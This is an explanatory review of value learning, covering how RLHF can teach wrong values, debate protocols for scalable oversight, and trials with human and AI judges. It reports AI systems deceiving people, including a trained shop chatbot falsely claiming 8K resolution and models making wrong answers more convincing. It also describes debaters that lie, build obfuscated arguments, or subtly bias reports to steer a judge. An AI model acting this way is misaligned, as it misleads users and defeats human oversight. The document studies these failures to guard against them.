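# Learning human values through debate, dialogue and models of human belief

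## Why people's feedback can teach an AI the wrong values

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, judgments or answers, so that an AI can act on it. The idea exists because nobody knows how to write human values down as a list of rules. People can often tell which of two outcomes is better without being able to state the principle behind their judgment, and a rule about what is good usually depends on many facts about the world. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) therefore treats values as something for a machine to learn from data. Developers ask people many questions about what is better or worse, train a model on the answers, and then train the AI to do well according to that model.

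People sometimes answer such questions incorrectly, and some kinds of mistakes do not average out with more data. If people always answered correctly, the only remaining difficulties would be in the machine learning.

### From comparisons to a reward

The most common form of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe its three stages. First, evaluators pick the better of two responses to the same request. Developers then train a reward model on these choices to predict how highly people would rate an output. Finally, they adjust the AI to make its outputs score as highly as possible on the reward model. Evaluators compare answers because, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, people can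 reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the comparisons into scores. Write r(A) for the reward model's score for answer A. The probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula predicts that an evaluator will pick A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Now suppose that 90 of 100 evaluators pick A. Training on this pair alone would widen the gap to ln 9, or about 2.2, where the formula predicts 90%.

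The formula treats each choice as a noisy measurement of a real difference in quality. Random errors average out over many evaluators, but a shared mistake does not. If those 90 people chose A because it contained a false claim that they all believed, the formula still gives a gap of 2.2, and the AI still learns to write answers like A.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. A policy is a rule that gives an AI's action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. A trajectory is the sequence of all the states of the world and all the actions in one run. The return is the total value of a trajectory, usually the sum of its rewards, with later rewards often counting for less. A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. Regret is the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of the policy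 the AI follows.

In textbook reinforcement learning the programmer supplies the return function, but in value learning it exists only in a person's head. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) identify three obstacles to the naive plan of showing a person every trajectory and asking what each is worth. The person may not see the whole trajectory, may see all of it but be unable to tell what it contains, or may know what it contains but be unable to say how much they value it. The distinction matters because a remedy for one obstacle can be useless against another.

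### When the person does not see what happened

The standard example is a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos of its attempts. Lang and Forré recount that the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. Closer attention would not necessarily have helped, because a flat picture may not show how far the hand is from the ball.

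A chatbot can exploit the same kind of gap with words. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built a simulated shop in which a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must choose among three products or buy nothing. The chatbot always had the table of product features, but the customer could learn them only by asking. One version was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluator had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement.

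The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after making their decision, learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that failed the requirement. For a suitable item, it was at most 1 and was higher the closer the price paid was to the cheapest suitable price.

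| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (item returned) | 64% | 23% |

By this measure, the average customer of the conventionally trained chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. The first row should worry developers, because satisfaction at the end of the conversation was practically the same for both chatbots, and anyone who looked only at that number would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. In one example, the conventionally trained chatbot told the customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. It had the correct table, so ignorance does not explain the claim, but it need not have intended to deceive the customer either. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*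 observes that a system trained on human answers may have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best.

The 200 participants were real, but the ratings used in training came from a large language model standing in for a human evaluator. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot trained to please a simulated person can mislead real people. Training on real people's approval might produce a weaker or different effect, but the incentive is the same, because the rating depends on what the evaluator expects to happen and the chatbot's words shape that expectation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, while all four kinds of misleading language that the paper tracked became more frequent in a marketplace test.

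The natural remedy here is to show the evaluator more, and this worked in the shop. It works when the outcome is easy to display and understand.

### When the person sees it but cannot assess it

If the trajectory is an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, the evaluator can read every line but may not be able to tell whether the proof is correct. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives examples closer to everyday life. Judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and judging a plan for a city's transit system can take more computation than any person could do. Supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully evaluate is a general problem that researchers call scalable oversight. It gets worse as the systems improve, because a more capable system can produce answers that are wrong in less obvious ways.

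*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this point, though the experiment is disputed. People checked a language model's work before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question about a long text and ten for each computer program. Training barely improved the answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. On the questions about texts, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

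In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll trace much of this to what they regard as serious bugs in the code. In the question-answering task, the software cut the texts so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in nearly nine cases out of ten, and the reward model did not see the text. A model in that position can raise its score only by sounding persuasive. When the three researchers repaired one of the three set-ups, the model's accuracy went up with training instead. They did not repeat the tests on human evaluators or rerun the programming task, so they have not fully refuted the original finding. Still, its percentages are poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. The shop experiment is safer to rely on because its chatbot had the information it needed to be honest.

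Other studies measure how easily people accept a wrong answer that comes with an argument, without training an AI on their feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI assistant argued for an answer in conversation with participants who got no feedback on their results. It persuaded them 81% of the time when the answer was true and 48% of the time when it was false. In a simpler version of the task, where participants got hints instead of a conversation, feedback reduced their reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4%. But nobody can give that feedback on the questions that scalable oversight is about.

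The form of the explanation matters too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user judges correct. Users accepted more of an AI's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was very high for one kind of explanation, and lowest when users saw an answer's merits and demerits side by side. This is a modest result about single answers, but it gives some reason to think that hearing the other side helps.

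### When the person cannot state what they want

Even evaluators with a full view and all the relevant expertise may have no settled preference to report. Psychologists have known for decades that people answer survey questions on which they hold no opinion, and that the wording can decide the answer. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in RLHF, and that developers then train on the results as though they were values. In two collections of human ratings, they looked for evaluators who gave inconsistent answers. Leaving out the most inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They do not think all feedback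 has this problem. Most people's choices are probably sound when one answer is plainly better than another. The problem arises with unfamiliar and value-laden questions, which matter most for value learning.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly evaluators hold the preferences they report. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant picked a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the muddled rival answer as specific and accurate. These results suggest that people's stated reasons for such choices are weak evidence of why they made them. The 91% is not an error rate for ordinary feedback, because no real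 annotation project swaps answers like this.

Bad labels like these are also hard to notice. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the preferences in a training set, the reward model's accuracy, the figure developers usually check, fell by less than one percentage point.

Lambert traces part of the difficulty to using a single score. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But the preferences evaluators express drift over time, change with the framing and are sometimes circular. They also reflect honesty, tone, length and much else, which the reward model has to combine into the single score r(A).

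### Ontologies, and two kinds of belief

An ontology is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. A robot hand's controller might use joint angles and contact forces. A person watching the hand thinks in terms of holding, dropping and missing, and people's values are about concepts like these. Lang and Forré formalize this by listing the features a person cares about and recording how strongly each one is actually present in each trajectory. The person may believe a feature is stronger or weaker than it is. In the misleading video, "the ball is in the hand" has a true strength of 0, but the evaluator believes it is 1.

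A belief about what the AI did is easy to confuse with a belief about the AI's own model of the world and the choices it makes based on that model. Suppose a household robot moves a vase from a low table to a shelf. An evaluator watching through a poor camera may think the vase is safely on the shelf when it is balanced on the edge, and will rate the robot's work too highly. The owner, standing in the room, can see exactly where the vase is but still be wrong about why the robot moved it. They may assume the robot knows children are coming to visit, when it was only clearing the table to wipe it and doesn't know anyone is coming. The owner's rating of the tidying may be perfectly fair, but their mistake causes harm later, when they don't mention the children because they think the robot already knows, and it leaves the scissors out.

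Lang and Forré's work concerns what evaluators believe the AI did. Users' beliefs about the AI's model of the world matter more in Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, a scheme by researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which an AI questions its user to learn their values and beliefs.

Researchers have responded to unreliable feedback in two main ways. One is to test people's judgments through argument before an AI learns from them, either in a debate between two AIs with a human judge or in a dialogue between an AI and its user. The other is to model the beliefs behind a judgment and use them to interpret it. For example, if an evaluator praises a robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball, the praise counts as evidence that the evaluator wants the ball held.

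## Debate between two AIs with a human judge

A person who cannot check an AI's answer may still be able to follow an argument about it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method. Two AIs argue over an answer in front of a human judge, and the one the judge picks gets the reward. The judge's verdict replaces the rating an evaluator would otherwise give on first seeing the answer.

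### How the game works

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

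Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped before Bob's answer, the judge would have picked Alaska for a bad reason. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

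The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one and neither has to lie. To win, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's statements. This rule keeps debates short, but Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find it unnatural. A judge who hears a moving argument and a misleading one from the same debater may go on believing the moving one.

Human verdicts are expensive, so developers would train a reward model to predict them and use it to judge most of the debates. After training, the AI can give its opening answer without a debate, because an AI that trains against a strong opponent scores best by opening with an answer it can defend.

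### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate the power of short debates with an example about counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576, which is 2 to the power of 20. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. She must then say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The true figures are 43,390 and 38,635, but hers have to add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice has to split that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds the range has shrunk to a single number, and Alice is making a false claim about whether it is prime. The judge has to do 20 additions and test one number.

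Bob chooses between two halves in each of 20 rounds, so the debate could have ended at any of 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge inspects only one path. If Alice's error is at a single number, a random path has about one chance in a million of reaching it. The path the judge sees is informative only because Bob chose it, and to choose it he had to know which half contained the error in every round.

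In most debates both sides have choices to make. Suppose Alice and Bob move alternately through a tree of the same size, with two options each time and Bob moving last. We can mark each of the million or so endings with the side the judge would favor there. One move before the end, Bob wins if either ending favors him. One move earlier, Alice wins if either of the positions she can move to is a win for her. Working backwards like this shows which side can win from the start, and if both play perfectly, the judge will favor that side at the ending they reach. A complete proof that Alice wins would have to list her best move against every possible series of replies, which comes to 2^10, or 1,024, endings, but the judge still needs to see only the one ending that the debate reaches.

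Written as a formula, the claim that Alice's answer to a question q is right becomes

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots \forall x_{20}\;\; H(q, x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{20}) = 1$$

Alice has a first statement x₁ such that, for any reply x₂ from Bob, she has an answer x₃, and so on until the judge H accepts her side.

A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps the judge needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a formula of this kind, with polynomially many moves and a polynomial-time H. A polynomial-time judge can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE by watching perfect play. A judge who checks the answer of a single AI with no opponent can settle only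 problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. For example, Go with a limit on the number of moves is a PSPACE problem, and a novice can see who won a game between masters without being able to find any of the moves.

### What the result assumes about the judge and the debaters

Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy. The proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never errs and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. With real people and AIs, debate works only if the judge evaluates the last step correctly, both debaters play well, and lies are harder to defend than to refute.

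A judge can be right about the last step of an argument without understanding the whole argument. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, agree that a mathematical object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that both of these are unique. If Alice then denies that the object is unique, a judge who has never heard of functors can see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and it should, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. People also suffer from belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need premises that the judge rejects to refute it. Debate is also not useful when neither side can show the judge the relevant facts, such as how a coin landed.

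There is better evidence that AIs can learn to debate well. One network can argue both sides, which keeps the debaters evenly matched, and this kind of training has produced superhuman Go and chess programs. But Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that it must lead to honest debate. Both debaters might become honest and, with no lies to expose, lose the skill of exposing them. A debater that went back to lying could then win easily.

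Unlike Go programs, debaters also have to learn what persuades the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that start with a set of possible judges and learn only from verdicts. In one constructed example, opposing debaters can give wrong answers to half of all questions, however long they train, while a cooperating pair makes at most one mistake. In that example, an opponent can defeat a correct answer whenever its defender hasn't found the argument this judge accepts, so losing a debate is weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

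In another example, the researchers train Bob only to keep his worst-case number of defeats low. This gives him no reason to refute anything, because in the worst case Alice is always right and he loses every time. Counting only the defeats he could have avoided fixes this.

The examples are tiny and artificial, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They still count against the assumption that competition is always the best way to learn from a judge. But cooperation is hardly a safe replacement. Lechner and colleagues' cooperating debaters already share the goal of finding the right answer, which training is supposed to instill. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it because the two could agree on the same lie.

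### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half was wrong. However, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports experiments with human debaters and judges in which this was often not possible. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that such a number is not prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into a million intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. At most two of these million claims are false. Bob has run the fast test and knows that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to say where. Alice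 doesn't know where the error is either. Whichever interval Bob challenges, her claim about it is almost certainly true.

A judge who knew this trick could forbid it, and Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. But they are worried because they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. A dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports their answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has a stock of plausible claims, many of them false, from which they can derive almost anything.

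The judge can't respond by distrusting every long argument, because honest arguments are often long too. If an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. Its honest defender and the author of an obfuscated argument would both say, correctly, that any given step is almost certainly fine. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws couldn't overturn them. They believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. For example, long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of something, but the expert may be unable to turn that experience into steps that a layperson could check.

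### Protocols that limit obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) has Alice write out the whole computation step by step, instead of having the debaters zoom in on parts of an argument. Bob can object to any step as she makes it, and the judge examines only the disputed step. An honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest one that can take exponentially many. The protocol also covers computations that involve chance. Alice states the probability of each outcome, and the two debaters jointly generate the random number that selects one. This prevents a dishonest Alice from picking a convenient outcome for every random event, as she could in the 2018 game.

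Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that to write everything out for a large piece of software, the AI would have to explain how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument that is short in a form an AI can check may be far too long to produce in a form people can judge.

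Prover-estimator debate again lets the debaters narrow the debate to a single subclaim, but it changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate moves there. If she is right about the direction of Bob's error, her reward is larger the further off he was. In the last round, the human judge decides whether she was right.

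Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. An obfuscated argument that would have won her the original game now gains her almost nothing.

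Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument if small doubts about the subclaims add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for arguments that are stable. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, and that the errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

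If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, overturning the claim that most do would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones. If a random quarter of the favorable studies were wrong, each would have a 1/4 chance of error and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof is far less stable because one false step invalidates it, so ρ is q for a proof with q steps.

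Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob with not much more computing power who beats her on average, even if her argument is unstable. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability; the July 2026 version corrects it. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones, which is the safer kind of error.

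The guarantee has practical drawbacks. Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight, so Alice has to divide her claims into few parts. Her guaranteed reward also shrinks with every round. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, it is 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a very weak training signal.

Bob's winning strategy in this protocol depends on what Alice does, and it works only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes both limitations. In its protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each individual question.

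Alice again divides her claim, but now she also says which subclaims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much the conclusion depends on each. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but at most 49 do. She must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random exposes her at least 26% of the time. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single false one might mislead the judge, and a random check would catch it only 2% of the time, so Bob would reject that argument as too sensitive.

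If every division has a ρ of at most 4, a lying Alice loses a five-round debate with probability at least 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times would then catch her with 99% probability. That is far fewer debates than the roughly 9.5 billion endings in a full tree with 99 subclaims at each of five levels. Alice gains nothing by hiding which subclaim is false, because Bob never needs to know.

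Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask the judge questions can work with substantially fewer human judgments. Verifying a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters therefore still takes about as much work as checking every step. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but not of an argument in which each step needs a person's judgment.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

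An honest winner usually has several arguments to choose from. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, can establish that it is by choosing evidence that also subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The debate question doesn't ask about the cause, and her opponent, Bob, can't win by objecting to true evidence.

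The paper, published in September 2026, contains a proof of this for doubly-efficient debate. Alice estimates probabilities from samples, so the rules allow her reports a small margin of error. She can use that margin to push every report slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact. No single report is far enough off for Bob to win a challenge, but the information about the hidden fact builds up over the rounds. Holland and colleagues would let Bob challenge the average of many recent reports, where random errors cancel out but a steady push does not. This gives the verifier more work and stops only this technique.

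Their proof measures how much a transcript reveals. It doesn't show that a judge would come to believe anything false, or that trained debaters would pursue such a hidden aim. The bridge example is more worrying for value learning than the theorem, because a judge who decides many debates may carry impressions from one into the next. An AI that learns from the later verdicts would then learn values that its own choice of evidence had helped to shape.

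### What a verdict says about values

Which vacation is best, unlike whether a number is prime, depends on the judge, or at least on what the judge would want after considering everything relevant. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes the goal as doing what people would want if they understood all the consequences. He connects this with reflective equilibrium, where someone has thought about a question for so long that their views no longer conflict. Nobody has time to think that long, so the debaters are supposed to find and present the arguments that would have mattered. A debate about what to do would then cover ethics as well as facts.

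Debate is better suited to the factual part. How long a passport takes is a matter of fact, and a debater can correct a judge who is wrong about it. Debate can help with two of the obstacles that Lang and Forré identified, which are that evaluators may not see something or may see it but be unable to assess it. It helps less when they cannot say how much they value an outcome. If the debaters agree on every fact, only the judge's preference remains. When that preference depends on wording, as with survival and mortality rates, Bob can point this out. The judge still has to choose, and none of the theorems implies that they would stand by that choice later.

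Irving gives the example of an experiment in which employers received identical résumés under different names and called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names. In a debate, one AI could tell the judge to ignore the name. This would help a judge who discriminated without noticing or wanting to much more than it would help one who was comfortable with the prejudice. An AI that learned from the second judge's verdicts would learn the prejudice too. Irving and colleagues leave open whether argument can move people away from mistaken moral feelings, and suggest testing whether bias falls as debates get longer.

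Decisions about values also tend to involve many considerations, while a debate follows one line of argument. Alice can sum up all the considerations and let Bob attack any part of her summary, but Irving and colleagues are confident in this only when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as addition. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle such tasks, because they lack a good way to combine related pieces of evidence. For example, ten studies that share one faulty dataset should not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Li and colleagues' protocol requires everyone to agree beforehand on a correct rule for combining subclaims. For a moral question,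 choosing that rule would already settle much of the debate.

### When the judge errs systematically

All these theorems assume that the human's judgment at the end of a debate is correct, but even rare errors matter a great deal. In 4,700 debates of the five-round example above, a perfect judge might catch a lying Alice only about five times, while a judge who gets 1% of the final questions wrong would make an honest Alice lose about 47 times.

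If three independent judges vote, a 1% rate of random errors falls to about 0.03%, but mistakes the judges share remain, as they do in RLHF. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of such mistakes. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, examines one of these biases as a problem for scalable oversight. The agenda suggests giving more weight to confident judges, letting judges discuss a case first, and giving them more time. It also assumes that someone could in theory know how good each output is, which is easier to accept for code than for a choice between values.

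Wrong verdicts can do even more damage during training. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which debaters would make d mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts make the total proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the share of wrong predictions eventually approaches the share of wrong labels.

Irving (2025) proposes debate rules that allow for the judge's mistakes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore choose up to that fraction of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions. Irving is unsure how much of this applies to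 debaters with realistic limits.

The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer every debate into the remaining 1%. Developers can observe the questions that debates produce and could measure ε over those instead, but they would still have to assume that people get most of them right.

In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare people's judgments with, and suspected that the rule makes Bob too strong. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on any one dispute, so if Bob chooses after learning the debate's topic, he may be able to mark every one that matters. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers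 for measuring ε. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the AI stopped making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this would set ε by what keeps the AI competitive rather than by what is safe.

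## Trials of debate and of value-learning conversations

The theorems about debate can't show how well real judges do, so researchers have tested whether debates make human and language-model judges more accurate. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback.

The debaters' task was easy in early experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters could help the judge simply by quoting the right passage from a text that the judge could not see. Judges answered questions about the text more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the text too. The main experiments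 of 2026 use debaters that are more capable than the judge but have no information that the judge lacks.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people believed before they read anything, because a judge who is right after a debate may have known the answer beforehand. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In each group, about half the participants held a correct general belief about their topic and the rest held a mistaken one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think American policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

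The study had 507 participants, and each judged only one debate or consultancy. Those who judged a debate chose one statement from a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater wrote three messages of up to 100 words and did not know what the participant believed.

| What participants did between their two answers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
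| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other participants | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, and it probably overstates the effect. That group happened to start well below 50%, and people who were guessing would have moved back toward 50% by guessing again. But the other three debate groups started near 50% and also improved, by 4 to 11 points, so some of the effect is probably real. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Their final scores are nine points apart, and with only about 90 and 80 people in the two groups, chance could easily produce that gap.

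More than two in five participants were still wrong after an ordinary debate, which makes their judgments a poor basis for training an AI. The researchers tried several ways to get more accurate answers from the same participants. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Group votes that gave confident participants more weight were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussion between participants did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's agenda had suggested both discussion and extra weight for confident judges, but this experiment supports only the extra weight.

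### Weaker AIs as judges

AIs would judge most debates in training, so their accuracy matters too. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also gave AI judges mistaken beliefs by writing them into the models' instructions. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to compare with the human ones because a model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions. Its performance without those instructions is better evidence of how it would judge.

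Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their experiments, one AI proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct, and the researchers compare its verdict with the known answer.

They score judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for approving everything. Take the solutions that really are correct. Precision P is the share of the judge's approvals that went to correct solutions, and recall R is the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. The F1 score combines them:

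$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves every solution is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

In June 2026 the researchers added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online report by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when it saw the solution alone, the solution with further arguments from its author (consultancy), the solution with the critic's first message, or a full debate.

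| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | First critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
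| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight cases as successes because debate clearly beat consultancy. But consultancy is a weak baseline in mathematics, because extra arguments from the solution's author made judges approve more wrong solutions. On mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge did as well after seeing the solution alone as after a full debate. Debate clearly beat both baselines in only four of the eight cases.

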